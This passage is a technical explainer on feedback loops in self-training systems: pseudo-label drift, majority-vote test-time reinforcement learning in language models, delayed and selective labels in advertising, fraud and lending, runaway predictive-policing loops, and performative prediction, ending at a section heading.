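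The category shrinks past the right size because the agent gives each uncertain reading its more likely label. If 100 readings each have a 30% chance of being a warning sign, about 30 are real, but the agent counts none. When the target is rare, most real signs have scores at which healthy readings outnumber them, so the agent counts most real signs as healthy. Even an agent that started from the correct 1% would label only 0.15% of readings as warning signs in the next round.

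The size of this error depends on the true base rate. If half of all readings were real signs, the agent's two kinds of error would cancel and its estimate would stay at 50%. If only 10% were real, an estimate that started at 50% would eventually settle at about 1.2%.

The remedy is to add up the probabilities instead of counting labels. The 100 readings with a 30% chance then contribute 30 to the total. The agent divides the total by the number of readings to get a new base rate, recalculates every probability with it, and repeats. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general method for estimating quantities that depend on unobserved categories. Saerens and colleagues proposed this use in 2002 for classifiers whose training data had the wrong base rate.

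The soft count also starts at 50% and falls to 23%, 12%, 7%, 5% and 4% over the first five rounds. It reaches about 1.6% after ten rounds and 1.1% after twenty, and with enough readings it settles at the true 1%.

Soft counting recovers the true rate only if the two score distributions are right. If healthy readings on the second pump averaged 0.1 instead of 0, the agent would mistake part of this shift for extra warning signs and settle on a rate of about 2.3%. The distributions also need to rest on evidence from outside the loop. If the agent re-estimated them each round from its own labels, mistakes in those labels could change the distributions as well as the base rate.

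### Taking a majority vote as the truth

A language model's pseudo-label for a question is often the majority vote among its own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this vote to set the reward for reinforcement learning on questions without an answer key. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it is later tested on.

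In the main experiments, the model wrote 64 answers to each question. Answers that matched the majority received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. The model trained on 32 of the 64, which made the rewarded answers more likely, and then voted again with its updated parameters.

More votes make the label more stable, but they do not always make it more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of error. The model's population majority is the answer it would give most often if it could answer without limit, and this answer may be wrong. A limited number of votes may also produce a different winner by chance. For a question with two possible answers, the probability that the label is wrong is

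U = (1 − B) × V + B × (1 − V)

where B is 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the probability that the sampled winner differs from the population majority. Wang and colleagues proved that V has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the number of votes grows. B stays the same however many votes the model casts.

Suppose 60% of the model's answers to a question are correct. A label based on one answer is wrong 40% of the time, and a majority vote over 33 answers reduces this to about 12%. If only 40% of its answers are correct, a label based on one answer is wrong 60% of the time, and the majority vote raises this to about 88%, because it removes most of the cases where a single answer would have been right by chance.

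Training on these wrong labels then makes the next vote less accurate. If it reduces the share of correct answers from 40% to 35%, a majority vote of 33 answers will be wrong about 96% of the time. No one can detect this from the votes alone, because a strong majority looks the same whether or not its answer is correct.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half the votes, or lose to a single popular mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correct answers are not always the most frequent, especially on complex problems, and that a majority label discards all information about the other answers. Soft counting, such as rewarding each answer according to its share of the vote, keeps some of that information, but a wrong answer with 60% of the vote would still get a larger reward than a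 right one with 40%.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues recorded this loop while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition. Almost all of the model's majority labels were wrong from the start. During training, the average share of answers that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

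The model's accuracy started at only 0.8%, so it could not fall much further. A more worrying result is that majority-vote training reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% on a much larger set of 1,351 mathematics questions.

Standard majority-vote training improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of five models and six question sets, reduced it in four, and collapsed in three. The 7-billion-parameter model and the model specialised in mathematics improved on every set. A method that rewarded the model directly for confidence, without a vote, collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations.

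An average score can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked accuracy on each problem while training three models. Across two sets of problems, the models could already reliably solve 44.5%. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, all solvable at the start, and the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before.

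The last two figures are not directly comparable, because a problem on which the model went from often right to always right raises the average but does not count as learned. Still, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the weakest model, became less accurate on 54% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, which was stronger on these problems by the end of training, became less accurate on only 0.8% of them.

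Lin and colleagues also tracked when correct answers disappeared on the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. By the final third of training, it almost never won, and Llama rarely recovered on problems where its performance had declined.

Before this happened, the winning answer often changed from one training step to the next. These changes became rare as the model settled on an answer, and test accuracy fell visibly only after that. A drop in the rate of change can therefore serve as a warning without an answer key, although it cannot show whether the model is settling on a right or wrong answer.

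The researchers used this signal to limit the damage. Their method reduces rewards while the winning answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips updates on questions where the model has settled on an answer after a period of competition. On Llama, the method reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60% to 28%. Average accuracy across four sets of problems was 29.2%, compared with 24.1% for ordinary majority-vote training. For the other two models, it was two to three percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

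Wang and colleagues instead made smaller updates when the vote was close, and replayed earlier unanimous answers if the model later changed its answer. This matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. On the 1,351 mathematics questions, the small Qwen model improved to 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%. But two runs on AIME 2025 still collapsed, and making smaller updates on close votes does not protect against a clear majority for the wrong answer.

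### Why majority labels often help

In the original experiments, Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2% without using the correct answers. Its average across four sets of questions rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy fell slightly on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on one set also improved results on others, so the model was doing more than settling on particular answers. The method also helped some models that had already been trained extensively in reasoning, including one that improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

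Majority-vote training can even make a model more accurate than its first majority vote, which couldn't happen if the model only learned to repeat its initial labels. The model votes again after each update, so it can produce better labels as it improves, and practice on one question can improve its reasoning on another.

A wrong label can also give mostly correct rewards. Suppose that, of 64 answers to a hard question, 12 are the same wrong number, six are correct and the other 46 are scattered among many other wrong numbers. The majority label is then wrong, so the 12 answers that match it wrongly earn 1 and the six correct answers wrongly earn 0. But the other 46 answers are wrong and correctly earn 0, so 72% of the rewards are correct.

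Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *From the Inside Out* that Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit" and see it as evidence that the zero rewards teach the model something useful. Yang and colleagues disagree, arguing that the model gets more reward for agreeing with itself, whether or not it is right, and that this limits what it can learn.

The example supports both views. The 46 correct zeros discourage real mistakes, which may improve the model's reasoning in general, but on this question every rewarded answer was wrong. The benefit also disappears as the model gives the popular wrong answer more often. When 56 of its 64 answers match the wrong label, two are correct, and six are other mistakes, only the zeros given to those six are right, which is 9% of the rewards.

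Zuo and colleagues reported that training on majority labels could work nearly as well as training on the true answers. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, however, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.2% before training, 51.6% after training on majority labels and 78.7% after training on true answers. Majority labels gave about 40% of the gain that true answers did. The 78.7% is a generous ceiling, because a model trained on the answers to its test questions can partly memorise them. But agreement rose much faster with majority labels than with true ones, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit.

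*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious than the original work, with which it shares some authors. It found that rewards based on a model's own signals run into limits as training scales up, but remain useful for training on small test sets. It also proposed using the point at which a model collapses to measure how well the model would respond to reinforcement learning.

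Other researchers have tried to keep the gains by being more selective. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the majority is strong, and otherwise rules out unlikely answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how checking answers with an outside tool can overturn a mistake that the majority shares.

### When self-training improves a classifier

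Training a classifier on its own labels can work like a majority vote among similar cases. Suppose an early version of the pump detector labels a group of similar readings inconsistently, and the next version gives them all the same label. If 80% of the first labels were right, the new detector will label every reading correctly, but if only 30% were right, it will get every reading wrong.

If three-quarters of all readings are in the better groups and one-quarter are in the worse groups, retraining raises overall accuracy from 67.5% to 75%, while accuracy in the worse groups falls from 30% to zero. Self-training improves the average when the gains in the better groups outweigh the losses in the worse ones, so a higher average does not mean that every part of the category has improved. The results on MATH-500 fit this pattern.

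A simple formula shows when wrong labels do no lasting harm. Let η be the share of real warning signs in a group of similar readings, and suppose that each reading has the same probability e of getting the wrong label. The share of positive labels in the group is then

e + (1 − 2e) × η

If e is below 50%, this share is above 50% exactly when η is, so a model that learns the share accurately will make the same decisions at a 50% threshold as one trained on true labels. The same averaging made some overly broad label rules harmless. With pseudo-labels, however, e is rarely the same for every reading, because a model gives similar answers to similar cases, so its mistakes cluster.

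The grouping must also match the true categories. If healthy and faulty readings form two well-separated clusters, a few wrong labels in each will do little damage. But if a single cluster contains both kinds, a model that gives the whole cluster one label will mislabel some of the readings however often it retrains.

Self-training can also help a classifier follow gradual change. For example, two separate clusters of readings might sit at opposite ends of a line that slowly rotates through half a turn. If the classifier retrains every few degrees, the clusters move only slightly between rounds, so nearly all of its labels stay right. If it waits until the clusters have changed places, it will label every reading wrongly. Retraining on those labels will confirm the error, because the clusters will be as distinct as before.

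*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) uses a rotating dataset of this kind to illustrate how self-training can track changing data. The paper extends earlier work by Kumar and colleagues that sets formal limits on the error of self-training when data change gradually. It applies self-training to malware detection, where new programs appear faster than analysts can label them.

The Android malware detector DroidEvolver updated itself using its own predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, so nobody had to label new apps after its initial training. When researchers later tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless apps to malware, its performance suddenly collapsed as it learned from its own errors. An improved version still deteriorated quickly when it relied on pseudo-labels alone.

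Alam and colleagues found that malware changes more than harmless software does, so classifiers are less confident about it. A single confidence threshold would therefore tend to discard malware and keep harmless software, much as the sky classifier discarded mixed cloud. Their method sets a separate, adjustable threshold for each class, applies mixup, and keeps the original human-labelled examples in the training data every month. It outperformed competing methods on all five malware datasets tested.

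## What happens to cases whose outcome has not arrived yet?

The second pump's outcomes are permanently missing because nobody logged them, but other outcomes are only late. Under the 24-hour rule, the pump agent can't label a reading healthy until 24 hours have passed without a failure. If it retrains three hours before a failure and treats "no failure so far" as "healthy", it learns from the first fault readings as examples of a healthy pump.

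*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) defines label delay as the time between a case's arrival and the arrival of its true label. Until then, the case sits in a pending queue. Statisticians call such a case censored because we know only that its outcome, if there is one, will take longer than the time already elapsed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives delays of 30–180 days for fraud labels and 12–36 months for consumer credit.

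### How late purchases look like a decline

Researchers formalised the problem in online advertising, where a system predicts how likely a click is to lead to a purchase. Suppose 2% of clicks do, after a delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. The share of purchases that arrive within a days of the click is

F(a) = 1 − exp(−a ÷ 10)

After seven days, 50.3% of eventual purchases have happened. Of 10,000 clicks, 200 will lead to a purchase, but 101 have done so by day 7. A system that labels the rest "no purchase" mislabels 99 clicks that will lead to a purchase, and measures a purchase rate of 1% instead of 2%. These errors all lower the measured rate, so more data won't average them out.

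| Age of the clicks | Share of purchases that have arrived | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 0.2% |
| 3 days | 26% | 0.5% |
| 7 days | 50% | 1.0% |
| 14 days | 75% | 1.5% |
| 30 days | 95% | 1.9% |
| 60 days | 99.8% | 2.0% |

A chart of these rates by click date would show sales collapsing over the past two months, although customers have not changed. A system that favours fresh data learns this false decline. If it trains on the last 30 days of clicks, it learns an average rate of 1.4%, and if it trains on the last seven, 0.6%. When a purchase earns $50, a click is worth $1, but the system trained on seven days would value it at 28 cents.

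The system can also overestimate the purchase rate. Suppose it gets 1,000 clicks a day and accepts each purchase as soon as it arrives, but waits 30 days before it accepts "no purchase" as final. Its 30,000 older clicks include 570 purchases, a rate of 1.9%. The 30,000 newer clicks add 410 purchases and no negatives, which raises the rate among labeled clicks to 3.2%.

*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) measured this inflation on public data from the advertising company Criteo, where 4.93% of ad views led to a purchase within 12 days. An ordinary neural network trained this way missed the true rate by 3.4 percentage points on average. The paper's method splits the 12 days into four periods and trains a separate output for each, using only cases whose outcome for that period is known. If hᵦ is the chance of a purchase in period b, given none earlier, the probability of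 a purchase within the 12 days is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄). The method cut the average error to 0.3 points.

Nearly all of the ordinary network's disadvantage came from the wrong base rate. When the researchers multiplied its predicted odds by a single constant, its error fell almost to that of the new method. But they chose the constant using complete labels from the last day of training, which a live system would not yet have. The delay made little difference on two private datasets where fewer than 1% of training cases were still pending.

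### Waiting longer

The simplest remedy is to wait w days before labelling anything. In the example, a wait of 30 days catches 95% of purchases and 46 days catches 99%. This assumes that customers today behave as they did w days ago. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) found that 13% of purchases in an older set of Criteo logs came more than two weeks after the click. But 11.3% of the traffic came from new campaigns, and a model two weeks out of date may have no data on them.

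Waiting also leaves fewer usable cases when data collection has to end on a fixed date. If the advertising system has 30 days and follows each click for w days, the number of purchases it can learn from is proportional to (30 − w) × F(w), which is highest when w is about 11. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proved that under such a deadline, waiting for a moderate window can work better than labeling immediately.

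*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes how some commercial systems record each click as a negative immediately, then add a positive duplicate if a purchase follows. Each click that leads to a purchase is eventually counted as both a negative and a positive, so a true conversion rate of p settles at p ÷ (1 + p). A rate of 2% becomes 1.96%, which hardly matters, but a rate of 25% would become 20%. The newest clicks are still all negatives because no purchases have been recorded for them yet.

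### Modelling the delay together with the outcome

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, let the age of a pending click decide how far it counts as a negative. One part of the model predicts p, the probability that the click ever leads to a purchase. The other predicts λ, the daily rate at which eventual buyers buy, which is 1/10 in the example. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the log-likelihood that training maximises. A purchase after d days adds

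log p + log λ − λd

and a click of age a with no purchase adds

log[1 − p + p × exp(−λa)]

The second bracket covers both users who will never buy and users who will buy but have not done so yet. For a brand-new click, the bracket equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the click has no effect on training. For a very old click, only 1 − p remains, and the click counts as an ordinary negative. In the example, a click with no purchase by day 7 still has a 1% chance of producing one, and by day 30 that chance falls to 0.1%.

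This works if the delays have the assumed shape. Suppose half of all buyers bought at once and the other half took 20 days on average. The mean would still be 10 days, but 65% of purchases would arrive in the first week. A system that assumed an exponential delay with that mean would estimate a rate of 2.6% instead of 2%. Yasui and colleagues found daily cycles in real delays, with patterns that differed between campaigns. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes delays that differ by advertiser, have long tails, often fit no standard family of distributions and can change over time.

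The delay estimate must also account for purchases that have not arrived yet. Among purchases that arrive within seven days, the average delay is only 3.1 days. A system that used this as the true mean would estimate that 90% of purchases arrive in the first week, and would correct its 1% only to 1.1%. Published delay figures can have the same flaw. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) reports how quickly fraud labels arrived for payments made in April and May 2026, using the labels known by October and leaving out fraud that nobody had yet reported. This makes reporting look faster than it is, though the distortion is probably small with five months or more of follow-up.

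Positive labels can be provisional too. Chapelle's model assumes that a purchase never reverses, but a customer may get a refund weeks later. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with this second delay.

### Reweighting early labels

Yasui and colleagues keep the early labels but change how much each one counts. For a click with features x, the weights are

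weight of a purchase = 1 ÷ P(arrived | buyer, x)

weight of a non-purchase = 1 − P(buyer, not arrived | x) ÷ P(no purchase yet | x)

For clicks that are seven days old, the weights are 1.99 and 0.99. The 101 known purchases then count as 200 and the 9,899 apparent negatives as 9,800, which restores the true purchase rate of 2%.

To estimate the weights, the researchers pick a past date and pretend that training took place then. They have the later records, so they can check which purchases would have been missing on that date. They then train a model to predict this from the features and the age of the click. The weights can differ between products, and the delays need not follow any particular curve. But the method assumes that delays now are like delays before the chosen date. If a campaign started last week for a product that people tend to buy long after clicking, it would get weights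 learned from products with shorter delays.

In tests by Tejera Vicente and colleagues, this method missed the true rate by 0.5 percentage points. Its predictions were almost as good as the four-period method's.

### Dividing by the share of positives that get a label

A system can also stop treating unlabelled cases as negatives. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied protein databases, which list proteins that belong to a category but never proteins that don't. They found by hand that 348 of 4,906 unlabelled proteins belonged in the category.

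Let y = 1 if a case truly belongs to the category and s = 1 if it has a positive label. A classifier trained on labelled against unlabelled cases learns P(s = 1 | x). Since only true members get labels,

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

If every true member has the same chance c of getting a label, the last term is c, and

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) ÷ c

For seven-day-old clicks, c is 50.3%, and dividing 1% by c gives about 2%. In an artificial test where 20% of the positives had labels, Elkan and Noto estimated c as 19.3% by averaging the classifier's scores on just 20 labelled examples.

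That way of estimating c would fail badly for advertising. It requires features that identify a true member with near certainty, and no feature of a click shows that the user will buy. If all clicks looked alike, the classifier would score each one at 1%, including the known purchases. The estimate of c would then be 1%, and the corrected purchase rate would be 100%. An advertiser has to estimate c from clicks old enough for their purchases to have arrived, and needs a separate c for each click age.

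### When slow buyers differ from quick ones

Elkan and Noto call their assumption "selected completely at random", and it fails when the delay depends on the features. Suppose an advertiser sells three products and labels all clicks after seven days:

| Product | True rate | Mean delay | Rate after 7 days | After dividing by 50.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone case | 1% | 1 day | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Shoes | 2% | 10 days | 1.0% | 2.0% |
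| Sofa | 4% | 24 days | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The correction is right for shoes, but it is twice what it should be for phone cases and half what it should be for sofas, so it can't be used to rank the products. A fixed wait has the same problem, since 30 days would catch 95% of shoe purchases but only 71% of sofa purchases. Chapelle's model and the weights of Yasui and colleagues can correct for the differences in the table if they let the delay vary by product and have enough old sofa clicks to learn from. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that most methods for a biased sample of positives either estimate each case's chance of getting a label or make very restrictive assumptions.

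Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) show in *TWICE* that the short-window purchase rate equals the long-window rate multiplied by the share of purchases that arrive in the short window. Labels from the short window alone therefore can't show whether few people buy or whether buyers take longer to purchase. Their system, built for the video company Kuaishou, labels each click after an hour and learns about delays separately, from purchases as they arrive.

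Today's purchases come from clicks on many earlier days, so if traffic doubled last week, short delays will look more common than they are. The system corrects for this by comparing each purchase with the expected number of buyers from each earlier period's clicks.

The researchers replayed 174 million advertising clicks, of which 0.64% led to a purchase within 30 days. A model trained only on the one-hour labels ranked a random buyer above a random non-buyer 90.8% of the time. A model given the final labels in advance, which is impossible in practice, did so 92.3% of the time. The new system reached 91.4% with a single delay curve for all clicks, closing about 39% of the gap between those two models. It reached 91.9%, closing about 73% of the gap, when the curves depended on ten features, such as the type of purchase and the device. Adding ten more features made almost no difference.

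In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic, the system increased purchases by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% compared with a system that already used reweighting. The researchers waited the full 30 days for purchases to arrive before calculating the results.

Fraud is harder because a label depends on someone noticing the fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes extrapolating from the cases customers report quickly, but warns that reporting speed may change and that early reports may not represent the rest. For company fraud, *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) found delays of up to 16 years between the violation and its announcement. The paper treats a "no fraud" label as reliable only after the label has stood for eight years. Some labels never arrive, including those that the agent's own action prevents.

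### Do faster labels always help?

Getting labels sooner does not help on every data stream. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that decides when to retrain a model as its data change. In the standard set-up, labels arrived 800 steps late. On one group of streams, cutting the delay to 200 steps raised the system's total utility score by 2,447 points, and removing it raised the score by 1,796. On a set of insect-sensor streams, removing the delay lowered the score by 21,179 points. These results show that responding to labels sooner can make performance worse, but they come from one retraining system and don't show that fresh labels made the underlying data less useful.

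Delay also affects how well an agent can measure its own performance. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes a method that counts each pending case using the model's own probabilities, then replaces those probabilities with the label when it arrives. As with the soft count of the pump's warning signs, the interim figure is only as good as the probabilities. In tests on artificial streams and four real datasets, the method recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision.

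### A provisional label that nobody revises

An agent can assign pseudo-labels to unresolved cases, and the damage then depends on whether it ever replaces them with the real outcomes. Suppose the advertising system gives each click without a purchase after seven days a soft label equal to the estimated chance of a later purchase, then retrains, updates the estimate and repeats. If the system correctly assumes that half of all purchases arrive in the first week, its estimated purchase rate settles at the true 2%. If it assumes 90%, the rate settles at 1.1%. Purchases after day 7 would reveal the error, but the system has already closed those cases. Hard labels are worse, because a 1% chance of a later purchase rounds to "no purchase" and the estimate stays at the first-week rate of 1%.

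Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming*, avoid this by throwing the provisional learning away. Their method, DELTA, predicts how long a user will watch a streamer over the next three days. Each day it does the following:

1. It updates a base model on the newest cases with complete three-day totals.
2. A second model estimates the totals for more recent cases, from their features and the one or two days of viewing recorded so far.
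3. The system copies the base model, trains the copy on these estimates and uses it for one day.
4. It discards the copy and keeps the base model, which has never trained on an estimate.

A wrong estimate can therefore spoil a day's predictions, but the base model can't learn from it. The method improved predictions on two real datasets. Its provisional labels also include a day or two of actual viewing, which pure pseudo-labels lack. Without such partial outcomes, the newest data are harder to use. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) found that existing methods for learning from unlabelled data struggled to make up for late labels.

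DELTA's base model is only about three days behind. With fraud labels that take 180 days to arrive, it would be six months behind, and the temporary copy would have to cover that whole period using estimates.

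## What changes when the agent acts on its revised category?

An agent that acts on its category can prevent some labels from ever existing, rather than just receiving them late. Suppose the pump agent shuts the pump down at each of its 585 flagged readings, of which 90 are real warning signs. No failure follows any of them, so the agent has to decide whether each shutdown prevented a failure or was unnecessary.

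The record fits two interpretations of the shutdowns. If the agent counts every shutdown as a failure averted, its measured precision is 100%, although the true figure is 15%. If it counts every shutdown as a false alarm, its measured precision is 0%, and it retrains on 90 of the 100 real signs as examples of a healthy pump. The next version then raises no flags, the pump starts failing again, and the agent has to relearn the signs from new failures. Collecting more of the same data would not help, because every new flag leads to another shutdown.

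The agent can get real labels by leaving the pump running after a random 5% of its flags. That gives about 29 informative cases, including four or five real warnings that end in failure. Four failures in 29 cases would put the precision between about 4% and 32%, with 95% confidence. This is enough to reject the agent's figure of 100%, but not to show whether precision is above 20%, the break-even point if a shutdown costs $10,000 and a failure costs $50,000.

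At those prices, the trial saves money overall. The failures cost about $225,000, but the agent saves about $292,000 on shutdowns. If a failure cost $500,000, the same trial would lose about $2 million. The calculation treats every flag as a separate decision, but real warnings come in runs, so the agent would have to ignore any further flags until the outcome was clear.

Actions can distort labels in other ways. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A police department that patrols where it has already recorded crime will record more crime there, which leads to more patrols and overstates that area's share of crime. A forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money, an example of what researchers call performative prediction. The forecaster's records may be complete and correct,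 but a different forecast would have produced different outcomes.

### When only accepted cases have outcomes

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains selective labels with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or committed another crime, the outcomes a bail risk score is meant to predict. The paper also cites findings that testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misstates their accuracy for all applicants.

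Retraining on accepted cases can make this much worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove it with an example in which every applicant would repay. One feature divides the applicants into groups of 90% and 10%. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to a fixed limit. Raising θ increases the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large one.

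With complete records, the best value of θ is 0, and the lender accepts everyone. At any higher value, it accepts only the small group, all of whom repay, so retraining raises θ to its limit. If that limit is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. The example is deliberately extreme, since this model can't raise its estimate for one group without lowering it for the other. But the error occurs without any change in anyone's behaviour or any wrong labels.

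Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to set a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and to train against a worst-case loss within those limits. For a standard linear model, the most that one round of this training can differ from training on complete labels is proportional to

share of applicants rejected × average gap between the limits

If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and can place their chances of repaying within a 20-point range, the product is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. If it knows nothing about their chances, the range is 100 points and the product is 0.40. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label.

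Setting narrow limits is harder when a person made the earlier decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who see information that the algorithm lacks. A loan officer might reject someone because of an interview answer that was never entered in the database. Rejected applicants then differ from accepted ones with identical records, so the accepted applicants are a poor guide to how the rejected ones would have behaved.

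Whether the missing outcome exists also matters. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden from labels that exist only after acceptance. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could show which. A rejected applicant has no loan to repay, so someone has to estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements as such estimates for patients whose treatment left their potential for recovery unknown.

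The agent could also fill the gaps with pseudo-labels. *Enhancing Counterfactual Classification via Self-Training* (Gao, Biggs and colleagues, 2021) does this for pricing. If a customer bought an item at $2, the model predicts whether the same customer would have bought it at $1, then trains on that prediction. The aim is to imitate a trial in which every customer gets a random price.

The method matched or beat competing methods in the paper's tests, but it assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both the price and the purchase, that the first predictions are fairly accurate, and that each customer had some chance of getting each price. The pump agent violates the last assumption because it has never left the pump running after a flag. Its pseudo-labels for that action would therefore come entirely from the detector it is trying to check.

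### When attention creates the records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled police patrols with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of them. Every day has two steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the neighbourhood it stands for.
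2. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

Even if both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of balls for each one settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

Now suppose that a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B has 52.4% of the crime, and if the officer divides patrols evenly, 52.4% of the new records also come from B. But once B gets 52.4% of the patrols, 54.8% of the new records come from B, so the officer sends more patrols there. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share eventually reaches 100%.

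This drift can take a very long time. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and neither neighbourhood has unusual luck, B will have only about 78% of the balls when the urn holds a million. Discarding old records speeds up the drift, because each new record then counts for more. The simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, trained it on only the latest 180 days of records.

Their other simulations used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The district with the most incidents in police records had 609, compared with 7 in a randomly chosen district, but the estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. By those rates, the first district should get 61% of the patrols. In an urn where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, the first district's share rose to 100%.

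Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the police are. If reports and police discoveries count equally and both follow the true crime rate, the researchers' formula gives Oakland's most-recorded district 60% of the patrols split between it and the second most-recorded district, instead of the correct 57%. Reports would help less if they depended on where the police already were.

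The correction discards discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police patrol each neighbourhood. If they go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. When the crime rates are equal, both neighbourhoods then supply the same number of records, because 90% × 10% and 10% × 90% both equal 9%. In 300 simulated years, PredPol's predictions varied wildly without this filter. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right proportions.

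Weighting each record by one over the patrol rate has the same effect without discarding anything. The pump agent can apply this to its random trial by counting each of the 29 cases 20 times, which restores about 90 real warnings and 495 false alarms. Neither method works for a neighbourhood that the police never visit. Both assume that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go, but the researchers cite considerable evidence that crime records vary by area and type of crime.

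### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the crime rate. *Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper that set out the general theory, covers models that change the world they predict. Let D(θ) be the data that result when the agent deploys a model with settings θ. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two goals:

- A stable point is a model that has the lowest possible error on the data it produces. Retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.
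- An optimal point is the model with the lowest error once each model is tested on the data that it would itself produce.

The agent finds a stable point by comparing models on fixed data, but it has to let the data change with the model to find an optimal point.

Suppose an agent publishes the chance that a small bank will fail, and nervous depositors raise the true chance to 10% + 0.8 × the forecast. If the agent forecasts 20%, the true chance is 26%. It retrains and forecasts 26%, which raises the true chance to 31%. After many rounds, the forecast settles at 50%, which is stable because a forecast of 50% makes the true chance 50%.

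It is also the worst forecast the agent could make, with an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest possible here. A forecast of 0% would make the true chance of failure 10%, and a forecast of 100% would make it 90%. The error would be 0.10 in either case. Both extreme forecasts are therefore optimal by this measure, although the second leads to nine times as many bank failures, because prediction error doesn't reflect whether a failure is bad.

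Retraining doesn't always settle. *Performative Prediction* proves that it converges on a stable point if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how much the training signal changes when the data change, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings. For the bank, the left side is 0.8. The pump agent that treats every shutdown as a false alarm fails the condition, because a tiny change in a score near the alarm threshold determines whether the pump runs or stops. The agent swings between flagging the real signs and ignoring them.

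The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, a model can be stable without being optimal or optimal without being stable. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show that stable models can be far from optimal, and give methods for finding the optimal model when the data respond to the model in sufficiently regular ways.

### Harmful models that look accurate

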